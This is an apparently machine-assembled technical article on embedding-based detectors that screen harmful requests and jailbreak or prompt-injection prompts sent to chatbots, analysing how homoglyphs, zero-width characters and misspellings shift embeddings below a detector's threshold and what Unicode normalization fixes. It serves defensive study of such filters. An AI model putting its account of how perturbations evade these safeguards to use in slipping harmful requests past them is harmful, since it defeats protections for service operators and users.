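# Embedding-based detection of harmful requests and its sensitivity to character-level changes

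## From characters to a verdict: the steps and the terms

An embedding-based detector flags harmful requests by comparing their meaning with that of known harmful requests. Developers place such detectors in front of chatbots and other services that take free text. A list of forbidden words misses requests that are reworded to avoid them, and embeddings are one way to address this. An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a model, called the encoder, computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The detector stores the embeddings of known harmful texts, called reference examples, and measures how close the embedding of each new request is to them.

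The encoder, however, receives only numbers that other software has derived from characters. A difference in encoding that no reader would notice can enter at the first conversion and survive to the last. A greeting from Hugging Face's *Quicktour*, a tutorial from the company behind much of the open software for language models, can illustrate the conversions: "Hello, y'all! How are you 😁 ?"

### From bytes to tokens

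A computer stores this greeting as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. The usual encoding, UTF-8, maps the bytes to code points, the numbers that the digital text standard Unicode assigns to characters. The code point for "H" is 72 (U+0048 in Unicode's hexadecimal notation), and the one for the grinning face is 128,513 (U+1F601). The greeting has 29 code points but 32 bytes, because the emoji takes four bytes and every other character takes one.

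Next, a program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens, the pieces that a model reads. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* lists four steps. A normalizer rewrites the raw text, a pre-tokenizer cuts it into word-like pieces, a splitting algorithm breaks those into tokens and looks up a number for each, and a post-processor adds any special markers.

Normalization means rewriting text into one standard form before further processing, so that equivalent spellings become the same string. How much it rewrites depends on the model. Hugging Face's *Normalization and pre-tokenization* shows the tokenizer of one widely used version of BERT, an encoder from 2018, lowercasing "Héllò hôw are ü?" and stripping its accents to produce "hello how are u?". Unicode's own normalization forms change less and keep capitals. The step is optional, according to Hugging Face's *Components*, and the tokenizer in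 the tutorial omits it. Unicode's forms would not have changed the tutorial's greeting anyway, because the emoji has no second spelling to merge and the forms leave plain ASCII (the 128 characters of basic English typing) untouched, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026).

The tutorial's tokenizer splits the greeting into eleven tokens: "Hello", a comma, "y", an apostrophe, "all", "!", "How", "are", "you", [UNK] and "?". Their numbers are 27253, 16, 93, 11, 5097, 5, 7961, 5112, 6218, 0 and 35. The 0 is the unknown token, [UNK], which some tokenizers emit for text they cannot build from their vocabulary. Here it replaces the emoji and loses which emoji it was, since any other emoji outside the vocabulary would produce the same eleven numbers. Tokenizers that work on bytes avoid this problem because the 256 byte values can represent any text. Adding a start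 marker and an end marker brings the greeting to thirteen tokens.

Two texts with the same token numbers get the same embedding from the same encoder, even if their bytes differ, so a change to the text can affect the verdict only if it changes those numbers. Whether it does depends partly on the tokenizer. In a Hugging Face example with a doubled space, BERT's tokenizer drops the extra space, while the tokenizer for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, keeps it as a separate token.

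### From tokens to one embedding

The encoder is usually a transformer, a neural network that gives each token a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and adjusts it based on the surrounding tokens. The greeting yields thirteen vectors, and a longer text yields more. A detector needs one embedding of fixed length, so a further step, called pooling, combines the vectors. *Creating Custom Models*, part of the documentation for the popular encoder library Sentence Transformers, gives the common order as transformer, pooling, then optional steps. One optional step, "Normalize", rescales the finished embedding and is unrelated to text normalization.

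Mean pooling takes the average. For token vectors $h_1, \ldots, h_N$ the embedding is

$$e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i .$$

Software that processes several texts at once pads the shorter ones with filler tokens, and a mask of ones and zeros excludes them from both the sum and $N$.

Averaging is common but not universal. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) describes it as one of two dominant methods; the other uses the vector of the start marker. *EmbeddingGemma* (2025) found that averaging beat a pooling step with extra trainable parameters in Google's small embedding model. *ReverseEOL* (2026), which draws embeddings from text-generating models without further training, found that the last token's vector worked best. It attributes this to a prompt that makes the model condense the text into one word. A character change that disturbs the end of a text may well matter more for such a model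 than for one that averages.

To compare two embeddings, detectors commonly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|} .$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator is the product of the lists' lengths, so the result depends only on their directions. A result of 1 means they point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at a right angle.

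Suppose an encoder produces vectors of two numbers instead of hundreds, and a request has three tokens with the vectors (5, 2), (3, 4) and (1, 6). The request's embedding is their mean, (9/3, 12/3) = (3, 4). One reference example has the embedding (4, 3). Both embeddings have length 5, so their cosine similarity is (3·4 + 4·3)/(5·5) = 24/25 = 0.96. If changing a character in the first word changes that token's vector to (−4, 5), the mean becomes (0, 5) and the similarity falls to 15/25 = 0.60.

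When a single token vector changes, mean pooling passes on $1/N$ of the change, which is a third here and a thirteenth in the greeting. Longer texts would therefore be less affected if the other vectors stayed the same, but a transformer recomputes all of them using the altered token. One changed character can also split a word into several tokens, which changes $N$.

Sentence Transformers' *Usage* gives an example from a small model whose embeddings have 384 numbers. "The weather is lovely today." has a similarity of 0.6660 with "It's so sunny outside!" and 0.1046 with "He drove to the stadium." The first pair scores much higher even though its sentences share no content words.

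This closeness comes from training. In 2019 the usual way to get a sentence embedding was to average BERT's output vectors. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) measured how well the similarities between these embeddings matched human ratings, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement in ranking. The averages scored 54.81, below the 61.32 of a much simpler method that averages one fixed vector per word. Training the network further on about a million labelled sentence pairs raised the score to 74.89. The pairs were ordinary English, so this training doesn't ensure that the encoder places an odd spelling close to the normal one.

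The same paper shows how much faster this design is for large volumes of text. Finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences took about 65 hours when BERT processed the sentences two at a time, and about 5 seconds with one embedding per sentence. A detector can likewise compute its reference embeddings once and then run the encoder once for each new request.

### From a score to a verdict

The comparison produces a score. In the simplest design, this is the highest cosine similarity between the request and any reference example. The detector flags the request if its score is at or above a chosen value, called the threshold. At a threshold of 0.80, the two-dimensional detector flags the original request (0.96) and misses the altered one (0.60). Scores are spread differently from one encoder to another, so a developer who changes the encoder has to set the threshold again.

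Two rates describe how well a threshold works. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the detector catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags by mistake. Google gives the formulas in its teaching material on classification:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN},$$

where $TP$ counts the harmful requests caught, $FN$ the harmful ones missed, $FP$ the harmless ones flagged and $TN$ the harmless ones let through. Plain accuracy misleads here because harmful requests are rare. If they make up 1% of traffic, a program that never flags anything is right 99% of the time.

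Moving the threshold trades one rate against the other. In an invented example, five harmful requests score 0.91, 0.84, 0.77, 0.69 and 0.58. Of ten harmless requests, three score 0.72, 0.61 and 0.55, and the other seven score below 0.50.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Recall | Harmless requests flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| 0.65 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
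| 0.50 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 3 of 10 | 30% |

If a spelling change lowers every harmful request's score by 0.10, recall at the 0.65 threshold drops from 80% to 60%. The developer can catch the missed request by lowering the threshold to 0.59, but that also flags a second harmless request, from a user who never altered a character, and doubles the false-positive rate to 20%.

Even a 10% false-positive rate would be far too high in deployment. Among 100,000 requests of which 100 are harmful, a detector with that rate and 80% recall catches 80 harmful requests and raises 9,990 false alarms. This gives developers a reason to set a high threshold, but many harmful requests then score only just above it, and a small drop in score makes the detector miss them.

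### Three kinds of "same text"

People use "the same text" for three different relations, and a finding about one of them need not hold for the others.

In the first, the string is identical down to the last byte and only the split into tokens differs. A vocabulary that contains "weather" may also contain "wea" and "ther", and both splits spell the same word. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, define the valid tokenizations of a string $x$ as all token sequences that decode back to it:

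$$\mathcal{T}(x) = \{\, t : \text{decode}(t) = x \,\} .$$

The tokenizer selects one split from this set, called the canonical tokenization, and in normal use it selects the same one every time. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes this for byte-pair encoding, the most common splitting algorithm, which applies its learned merges in a fixed order. A person who types a request into a service can therefore change the split only by changing the string. Alternative splits arise when an engineer prunes or replaces a tokenizer after training, or when someone feeds token numbers to a model directly.

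Such splits still show that an embedding depends on the tokens as well as on the string. Ghosh and Jyothi took sentence embeddings from three language models and used cosine similarity to look for each sentence's translation in another language. All three models found the right translation most often with the canonical split, and less often with random or character-by-character splits of the same sentences. These were general text-generating models without special training for embeddings, so the result is weak evidence of how large the dependence is in a detector's encoder.

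In the second relation, the strings differ but Unicode counts them as equivalent. The last letter of "café" can be a single code point (U+00E9) or a plain "e" followed by a combining accent (U+0065, U+0301). The two should look identical on screen, but the first spelling of the word has four code points and five bytes, and the second has five code points and six bytes. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Normalization*, programs should always treat such pairs as equal, and normalizing both strings is an easy way to do this. Unicode also recognizes a looser equivalence, such as between "¼" and "1/4", in which the strings may look different and the difference sometimes carries meaning. A tokenizer without a normalizer doesn't apply either equivalence.

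The third relation exists only for a human reader. If the Cyrillic letter "а" (U+0430) replaces the Latin "a" (U+0061) in "weather", the word looks unchanged. The Cyrillic letter is a homoglyph, a character that looks like another but has a different code point. A misspelling such as "wether" is another example, since readers easily correct it although programs receive a different string. Changes to individual characters or their encoding are called character-level perturbations when they don't affect a human reader's understanding. The term also covers Unicode's equivalent spellings. Unicode publishes exact rules for merging these, but no standard defines every change that a reader would still understand.

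For a detector, then, the cases that matter most are the ones in which the string itself has changed, and they raise two questions. Does text that nobody has normalized before tokenization get a different embedding from its ordinary spelling? And when is that difference large enough to make the detector miss? Write $s(x)$ for the score of a harmful request $x$, $s(x')$ for its score after the change and $\tau$ for the threshold. The change causes a miss exactly when

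$$s(x) \ge \tau > s(x') ,$$

which requires the score to fall by more than the margin $s(x) - \tau$. In the two-dimensional example the margin was 0.16 and the fall was 0.36.

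## How detectors compare a request with known harmful examples

The way a detector computes a request's score determines how far that score can fall before the detector misses the request. Developers mainly use three scores: the request's highest similarity to any reference example, its similarity to the average of the examples, and the output of a classifier trained on embeddings. In the formulas, $e$ is the request's embedding and $r_1, \ldots, r_N$ are the embeddings of the reference examples. These embeddings all have length 1, so the cosine similarity of any two is their dot product.

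### Highest similarity to any example

The simplest rule, introduced above, keeps the best match:

$$s(x) = \max_{1 \le i \le N} \; e \cdot r_i .$$

Comparing a request with known harmful examples needs no training, so a developer who learns of a new kind of harmful request can add an example immediately. The closest match also shows why the detector flagged a text.

WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guard* documents a deployed version of this method, a filter that the software company sells as part of a gateway to language models. An administrator lists denied phrases, and the filter blocks any prompt (the text sent to a language model) whose similarity to one of them reaches a threshold, 0.65 by default. WSO2 advises administrators to start there and adjust, and gives 0.85 as an example of a strict setting and 0.50 as a loose one. An outside provider computes the embeddings; the sample configuration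 uses an OpenAI encoder that produces 1,536 numbers per text. None of the listed settings covers text normalization, so an altered spelling presumably reaches the provider as typed, unless other software cleans it first.

The rule works best on requests that resemble the stored ones. In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) stored 13,811 English jailbreak prompts, written to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules. They started with 15,237 prompts from a public dataset, removed duplicates and malformed entries, and kept those that at least one of two other safety models confirmed as unsafe. Their encoder, BGE-M3, represents each text as 1,024 numbers.

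They then measured recall on four test sets, holding the false-positive rate to about 1%. In English, the detector caught 91.9% of the unsafe prompts in a set made up largely of familiar attack templates. It caught 25.6% in a test set from the same dataset as the stored examples, 23.0% in a more varied benchmark, and 3.3% in Aegis, a broad collection of unsafe content. None of these prompts had altered characters, so this kind of detector can miss most harmful requests in varied traffic even when users spell everything normally.

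The threshold that met the 1% limit in English also varied widely. It was 0.60 for the template-like set and 0.79 for the set that shared its source with the stored examples. Alanova and colleagues also propose a single threshold of 0.66 for all languages, intended to keep false positives near 1%. However, they report in their appendix that a threshold of 0.725 flagged 28.4% of the harmless English prompts in one test set, and a lower threshold would flag at least as many.

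Storing more examples doesn't solve the problem, because at a fixed threshold it can make the detector flag more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. An extra example can raise a request's highest similarity but never lower it. When Alanova and colleagues used all of their examples instead of a quarter of them, recall on one English test set rose from 94.8% to 98.1%, but the false-positive rate rose from 63.2% to 80.1%.

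Some detectors use more than one match. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) bases its score on the three most similar stored prompts, so a single odd example affects the score less. If a prompt matches none of them closely, the detector then compares it with stored descriptions of attack strategies.

### Similarity to the average of the examples

A detector can also replace all the examples with their average, called the centroid:

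$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i , \qquad s(x) = \frac{e \cdot \mu}{\|\mu\|} .$$

A detector that averages the embeddings of its harmful examples stores one vector and makes one comparison per request, however many examples it averaged. Averaging can make detection less accurate when the examples differ from one another. Suppose there are two examples, with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their centroid is (0.5, 0.5), and an exact copy of either example has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to it, while a harmless request whose embedding points midway between them scores 1.

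The centroid can therefore rank harmless texts above harmful ones. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, analyses this for detectors that compare a chatbot's responses with the centroid of safe responses. The algebra is the same for harmful requests. If $\mu_h$ and $\mu_b$ are the average embeddings of harmful and harmless texts, the average score of harmful texts exceeds that of harmless ones by

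$$\frac{\|\mu_h\|^2 - \mu_h \cdot \mu_b}{\|\mu_h\|} ,$$

which can be negative. In the example with two numbers it is −0.29. Harmful examples alone cannot reveal the sign, because it also depends on where the harmless texts lie.

A detector can score a text's embedding $e$ as $e \cdot (\mu_h - \mu_b)$, where $\mu_h$ and $\mu_b$ are the average embeddings of harmful and benign texts. The average score of the harmful texts is then higher by $\|\mu_h - \mu_b\|^2$, which is never negative, but the two groups' scores can still overlap. Kadadekar measured this overlap with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen text from one class scores higher than a randomly chosen text from the other. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Across four encoders and two collections of human-labelled responses, the safe centroid had an AUC of 0.457 to 0.545, while the difference between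 the averages had an AUC of 0.588 to 0.738 on the same embeddings. In one of the collections, ranking responses by length worked better than the safe centroid with every encoder.

These tests compared safe and unsafe responses to the same prompts, so topic could not distinguish them. A centroid may do better on requests, because harmful ones often differ from harmless ones in topic. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) addresses both weaknesses. The method first trains the encoder further to separate harmful and harmless prompts, then groups each class into clusters and stores a centroid for each cluster. It classifies a prompt by its distance from the nearest harmful centroid and from the nearest harmless one.

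A centroid can also represent the requests a service allows. Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation* (2026), used one to filter requests to a Japanese chatbot about export controls. They averaged the embeddings of 86 on-topic questions and refused any request whose similarity to the average was below a threshold. They chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on those questions and 86 off-topic ones, and compared the filter with a linear classifier trained on the same 172 texts.

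To test the centroid filter and the classifier, they added between one and five export-control terms to 336 off-topic questions. With the largest of five encoders, the centroid filter refused at least 98.5% of the questions, while the classifier's refusals fell from 98.2% with one added term to 51.5% with five. With each of the other four encoders, the classifier refused more questions than the centroid filter at every number of added terms. They conclude that centroids are more robust, but their tables support this mainly for the largest encoder.

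A filter that accepts only requests close to the centroid of allowed examples can refuse a request because of a misspelling, whereas a detector of harmful examples can let a misspelled request through. The filter's errors therefore affect people who mistype rather than the service. WSO2's filter supports both arrangements, since an administrator can enter allowed phrases as well as denied ones.

### A classifier trained on embeddings

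Instead of measuring similarity, a developer can train a classifier on the embeddings of both harmful and harmless texts. The simplest is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the embedding by a learned weight, adds a constant $b$, and converts the sum into a value between 0 and 1:

$$z = w \cdot e + b , \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-z)} .$$

The detector flags the request if $p \ge \tau$. This threshold forms a flat boundary in embedding space, with flagged texts on one side.

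Decision trees can form more complicated boundaries. A tree is a sequence of tests on single numbers in the embedding, such as whether the seventeenth number is above 0.03, and each path through the tests ends in a prediction. A random forest trains many trees on random parts of the data and combines their predictions. XGBoost builds trees one after another, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

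Two studies that appeared in late 2024 compared these methods. Ayub and Majumdar, in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, looked for prompts that try to override a developer's instructions to a language model. They collected 467,057 distinct prompts from public datasets, 23.5% of them malicious, and held back a fifth for testing. The AUC depended more on the classifier than on the encoder:

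| Encoder (numbers per embedding) | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small (1,536) | 0.637 | 0.726 | 0.764 |
| GTE-large (1,024) | 0.612 | 0.690 | 0.731 |
| MiniLM (384) | 0.608 | 0.687 | 0.730 |

Ayub and Majumdar also plotted the embeddings in two dimensions and saw no clear line between the classes, which they took as a reason to prefer tree-based classifiers. With one of their plotting methods, the two dimensions captured only about a quarter of the variation, so a linear boundary might not have been visible in the plot. The weak results for logistic regression, which uses a linear boundary, are better evidence for preferring trees.

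The best combination had a reported recall of 0.870, a precision (the share of flags that are correct) of 0.867, and an AUC of 0.764. The recall and precision can't both describe the malicious prompts alone, because the false-positive rate would then be about 4% and the AUC at least 0.83. The three figures are consistent if Ayub and Majumdar averaged precision and recall over both classes, weighted by size, and calculated the AUC from yes-or-no verdicts. In that case, their best detector caught roughly 56% of malicious prompts and flagged about 4% of harmless ones.

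The other study compared trained classifiers with matching against stored examples. In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, which first appeared in December 2024, Galinkin and Sablotny (2025) of NVIDIA used 17,085 prompts, of which 1,580 were jailbreaks. They tried four encoders with random forests, XGBoost, small neural networks and a database of labelled examples. The database held both harmless prompts and jailbreaks, and its best version gave a new prompt the label of its closest match.

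They ranked the detectors by F1, a score of up to 1 that combines precision and recall. On held-out prompts, the best random forest scored 0.833 and the best database 0.793. The database missed fewer jailbreaks than the forest (12.0% against 21.9%) but wrongly flagged over three times as many other prompts (3.1% against 0.9%). These results don't show which would catch more jailbreaks at the same false-positive rate.

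The same forest's results varied widely on new data. It had an F1 of 0.960 on JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks and ordinary prompts from online communities. That score may be high partly because JailbreakHub and most of the training prompts come from the same earlier research project, by Shen and colleagues. On ToxicChat, a dataset of conversations between real users and chatbots, the forest had an F1 of 0.283 and missed 81% of the jailbreaks.

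Jayathilaka (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Prompt Injection Detection for LLMs Using Federated Learning*, trained logistic regression on MiniLM embeddings and classified all 102 test prompts correctly. Only 51 of them were malicious, which is too few to rule out a true miss rate of almost 6% at the 95% confidence level, even if they were a random sample of malicious prompts. Jayathilaka attributes the perfect result to the small, controlled dataset.

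In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) compared seven classifiers using 30,568 prompts and embeddings of 384 numbers. They report 95.9% recall at 37.6 milliseconds per request, compared with 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2, a language model that Meta trained to classify unsafe text. Their default threshold was 0.25, but they had to lower it to 0.03 to detect one family of disguised prompts well. Such a classifier's output looks like a probability, but the same value can mean different things for different kinds of text.

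Computing the embedding takes most of the time in Ahmed and colleagues' system, whichever classifier is used. The classifiers differ more in what they store and what data they need. The figures below are calculated for embeddings of 1,024 numbers, Alanova and colleagues' 13,811 examples, and the best tree settings that Galinkin and Sablotny found.

| Rule | What it stores | Work after embedding | Examples it needs |
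|---|---|---|---|
| Highest similarity | 14.1 million numbers (about 57 MB) | 13,811 dot products | Harmful |
| Centroid | 1,024 numbers | One dot product | Harmful |
| Logistic regression | 1,025 numbers | One dot product | Harmful and harmless |
| Random forest | 100 trees of up to 20 levels | At most 2,000 tests | Harmful and harmless |
| XGBoost | 2,048 trees of two levels | At most 4,096 tests | Harmful and harmless |

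Rzepka and colleagues note that standard software for approximate search can go through thousands of stored embeddings in under a millisecond, so even the longest search is fast. Besides harmful examples, all the rules need harmless requests for choosing a threshold. Stored examples and centroids are the easiest to update, because a developer only has to add a vector or recalculate an average, whereas a classifier needs retraining.

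### How far an embedding can move before the verdict changes

Suppose a harmful request has similarity $s$ to a reference example. Someone changes the request's spelling, and the altered request has similarity $c$ to the original. Together, $s$ and $c$ limit the altered request's similarity to the reference example without determining it exactly.

Measured as an angle, the original request is $\arccos s$ away from the example, and the altered request is $\arccos c$ away from the original. The angle between the altered request and the example can't exceed the sum of the two, just as a direct route can't be longer than a detour. A larger angle means a smaller cosine, so if $e'$ is the altered request's embedding and $r$ the example's,

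$$e' \cdot r \;\ge\; \cos(\arccos s + \arccos c) \;=\; sc - \sqrt{(1-s^2)(1-c^2)} ,$$

as long as the angles add up to no more than 180 degrees. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, derived this bound to speed up searches in databases, and argues that no tighter one is possible from $s$ and $c$ alone.

The worst case occurs only if the embedding moves directly away from the example. To see what happens otherwise, split both vectors into a part along the original embedding $e$ and a part at right angles to it:

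$$e' = c\,e + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;u , \qquad r = s\,e + \sqrt{1-s^2}\;v .$$

Here $u$ and $v$ have length 1 and are at right angles to $e$. Multiplying the two gives

$$e' \cdot r = sc + \sqrt{(1-s^2)(1-c^2)}\;(u \cdot v) .$$

The last factor, $u \cdot v$, lies between −1 and 1, with −1 the worst case. If the spelling change has no preferred direction, $u \cdot v$ averages zero and the new similarity is about $sc$.

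Take a request with $s = 0.85$ and a threshold of 0.75:

| Similarity of altered to original request ($c$) | Typical new score ($sc$) | Worst possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.842 | 0.767 |
| 0.95 | 0.808 | 0.643 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 | 0.535 |
| 0.85 | 0.723 | 0.445 |

At $c = 0.90$, the detector typically still flags the request, with 0.015 to spare, but in the worst case the score falls to about 0.535. For a guarantee, the altered request must stay within the difference between the two angles:

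$$c \;\ge\; \cos(\arccos \tau - \arccos s) .$$

With these numbers, the angles are 41.4 and 31.8 degrees, so only values of $c$ above about 0.986 guarantee the verdict. The typical score falls below the threshold when $c$ is below $\tau / s$, or about 0.88. Between 0.88 and 0.986, the outcome depends on the direction of the shift.

Individual scores vary around the typical value $sc$. For a random direction among $d$ dimensions, $u \cdot v$ has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d-1}$. With 384 numbers per embedding, the new score at $c = 0.90$ is therefore about 0.765, with a standard deviation of 0.012, and about one random shift in ten would cause a miss. With 1,024 numbers, about one in fifty would. Real shifts are unlikely to be completely random, because transformer embeddings can share large common components, as Kadadekar notes, and misspelled texts may well shift in similar directions.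 The product $sc$ is therefore best treated as a rough guide, and the value of $c$ after a spelling change has to be measured.

The threshold makes a large difference. At WSO2's default of 0.65, a request with $s = 0.85$ is certain to be flagged if $c$ is at least 0.953. At 0.79, the strictest threshold Alanova and colleagues needed in English, $c$ must be at least 0.994. The encoders differ, so this compares only the arithmetic.

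If a detector stores many examples, the bound applies to the closest one. The real score may be higher, since the altered request might move towards a different example. The same formulas apply to a centroid if $r$ is the centroid rescaled to length 1.

A shift in the embedding can also cause false alarms. Schubert gives the corresponding upper limit on the score, $\cos(\arccos s - \arccos c)$, when the shift is the smaller of the two angles. At $c = 0.90$, a harmless request that scores 0.65 could rise as high as 0.916, although a shift without a preferred direction would typically lower it to 0.585. Under this simple model, random spelling noise causes misses more readily than false alarms.

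Logistic regression has a similar bound. The straight-line distance between two embeddings of length 1 is $\sqrt{2 - 2c}$, so the value $z$ can fall by at most

$$\|w\| \sqrt{2 - 2c} .$$

A threshold $\tau$ on the probability corresponds to $z_\tau = \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$. Dividing the margin by the length of the weight vector gives the request's distance from the boundary, $m = (z - z_\tau)/\|w\|$. The verdict is certain to stand if

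$$c \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{m^2}{2} .$$

Suppose $\|w\| = 10$, $b = -3$ and $w \cdot e = 5$. Then $z = 2$ and the classifier's output is 0.88. At a threshold of 0.5, $z_\tau = 0$ and $m = 0.2$, so the verdict cannot change if $c$ is at least 0.98. If $c$ is 0.90 and the shift has no preferred direction, $w \cdot e$ drops to about 4.5 and the output to 0.82. The bound alone would allow the output to fall to 0.08. Lowering the threshold to 0.25, the default that Ahmed and colleagues used, reduces the guaranteed minimum for $c$ from 0.98 to 0.952, but usually increases false positives.

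Random forests and XGBoost have no comparable formula. If a number in the embedding lies just above a tree's cut-off, a tiny change can send the request down a different branch. Combining many trees usually reduces the effect, but no value of $c$ below 1 guarantees the same verdict for every request. Developers have to test these classifiers on altered texts to learn how stable they are.

*Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the movement itself as a warning sign. It compares a suspect prompt with a clean version and computes the drift, $1 - c$. A large drift suggests that someone has inserted instructions. Despite the name "zero-shot", the method first trains the encoder further on pairs of clean and manipulated prompts. It then fits one bell curve to the drift scores of the clean pairs and another to those of the manipulated pairs, and places the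 threshold near where the curves cross.

Across four encoders tested on 51,603 pairs, accuracy ranged from 90.8% to 95.6%. False-positive rates ranged from 1.7% to 5.5%, although Sekar and colleagues had set a limit of 3%. One of their five attack categories covers special characters, formatting tricks and obfuscated wording. The method flagged 95.9% to 98.2% of these prompts, a higher share than in any other category. That fits the idea that unusual characters move an embedding a long way, but the category mixes several kinds of change, and the encoders had trained on similar pairs.

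Two features of Sekar and colleagues' test would be hard to reproduce in a live service. They aimed to flag about half of all pairs, and half of their test pairs were manipulated, whereas harmful requests are normally rare. Their method also needs the clean version of each prompt, but a live detector receives only what the user typed, so it would have to produce a clean version itself.

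## What normalization merges and what it leaves different

A detector that receives only the user's text can still convert it to a standard form before computing the embedding. Unicode's normalization forms do this for spellings that Unicode defines as equivalent. They merge fewer spellings than a reader might expect, and some tokenizers don't apply them.

### Canonical and compatibility equivalence

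Unicode often has several ways to write the same character, partly because it took in the characters of older encodings. The Unicode Consortium calls two strings canonically equivalent if they represent the same abstract character and should always look and behave alike. The two spellings of "café" are canonically equivalent, and so are the Swedish letter Å (U+00C5) and the angstrom sign (U+212B), which stands for a unit of length. The order of accents can also vary without visible effect. For example, a "q" with one dot above and one below is the same character whichever dot comes first in the string.

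The looser equivalence, such as that between "¼" and "1/4", is called compatibility equivalence. It also covers full-width letters such as "ｔｅａ", which match the width of Chinese characters in East Asian text. Other examples are superscripts, circled digits, the single character "ﬁ" that typesetters use for "fi", and the no-break space, which looks like a space but prevents a line break.

### The four normalization forms

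Unicode defines four forms, named by their letters. D stands for decomposition, C for composition, and K for compatibility (the C was already taken).

All four forms first break characters into their parts, repeating this until nothing is left to break up. NFD and NFC use only canonical equivalences, while NFKD and NFKC also use compatibility ones. All four then sort accents into a fixed order. NFD and NFKD stop there, but NFC and NFKC go on to recombine letters and accents into single characters wherever the standard allows it.

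| Text | NFC | NFD | NFKC | NFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "café", é as one code point | no change | e + accent | no change | e + accent |
| "café", e + accent | é | no change | é | no change |
| "ｔｅａ" (full-width) | no change | no change | tea | tea |
| "ﬁne" (one character for "fi") | no change | no change | fine | fine |
| "2⁵" | no change | no change | 25 | 25 |
| "ｃａｆé" (full-width, then é) | no change | ｃａｆe + accent | café | cafe + accent |

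The last text is different in each normalization form, with 11 bytes in NFC, 12 in NFD, 5 in NFKC and 6 in NFKD.

The K forms turn "2⁵", two to the fifth power, into "25", which shows why the Unicode Consortium warns against applying them blindly. The K forms can also leave differences where a reader expects none. For example, they turn "¼" into a 1, a fraction slash (U+2044) and a 4, which still differs from "1/4" typed with an ordinary slash.

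NFC is much safer. Web standards recommend it for all content, and most text is already in NFC, so software mainly has to check that nothing needs changing. NFC leaves Latin-1 text unchanged. Latin-1 covers the first 256 code points, which include the common accented letters of Western Europe.

Joining two normalized strings can produce one that isn't normalized, for instance when the second begins with a combining accent. Software that adds its own text to a request should therefore normalize the finished string. A normalized string stays normalized when it is cut short. Later versions of Unicode won't change a text's normalized form if the earlier version already included all its characters.

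### What a merge guarantees

The Unicode Consortium's main design goal was that equivalent strings have exactly the same normalized form. If $x$ and $y$ are canonically equivalent, then

$$\text{NFC}(x) = \text{NFC}(y) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{NFD}(x) = \text{NFD}(y) .$$

If they are compatibility equivalents, the same holds for NFKC and NFKD. To see what follows for embeddings, write $n$ for the normalizer, $t$ for the rest of the tokenizer and $f$ for the encoder. The embedding of a text $x$ is

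$$E(x) = f(t(n(x))) .$$

If $n(x) = n(y)$, the two texts have the same tokens and therefore the same embedding. Their cosine similarity is 1, and they get the same result under every scoring rule in the previous section. This also holds for reference examples, as long as the detector normalizes them the same way as requests. A developer who adds a normalizer to a working detector should recompute the stored embeddings, because normalization may change some of the examples.

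When $n(x) \ne n(y)$, $x$ and $y$ are not guaranteed the same embedding. A byte-level tokenizer always gives the two normalized texts different tokens, since its tokens decode back to the exact bytes. The encoder may still place them close together if it was trained to. A tokenizer with an unknown token can instead give unrelated texts the same tokens, as it does with any two emoji missing from its vocabulary.

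### What the forms leave different

No normalization form merges homoglyphs from different alphabets, so a "weather" that contains the Cyrillic "а" stays a different string in all four forms.

Normalization also leaves misspellings such as "wether" unchanged, because Unicode's rules apply to characters, not words. It keeps accents too. The normalization forms change how a string stores the accent in "Hokkaidō", but none of them removes it to produce "Hokkaido".

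Many invisible characters survive as well. The K forms turn a no-break space into an ordinary space, but they leave a zero-width space (U+200B), which marks a possible line break without taking up room, unchanged. If one falls inside "weather", a reader sees no difference, but the tokenizer receives an extra code point.

Deleting every invisible character would be a mistake in some languages. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) gives a Persian example in which six letters mean "names", but the same six mean "a letter" when a zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) is placed between the fourth and fifth. The non-joiner stops the letters on either side from joining, so readers can see the difference.

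### The separate standard for look-alikes

*Unicode Security Mechanisms* (UTS #39) contains a test for strings that look alike. The test is mainly meant to protect identifiers, such as usernames and web addresses, from imitation.

The test computes a comparison form called a skeleton. For text that runs from left to right, the procedure is:

1. Convert the string to NFD.
2. Remove the characters that Unicode classes as ignorable by default, which include zero-width joiners and non-joiners.
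3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype, a representative of the characters that look like it.
4. Convert the result to NFD again.

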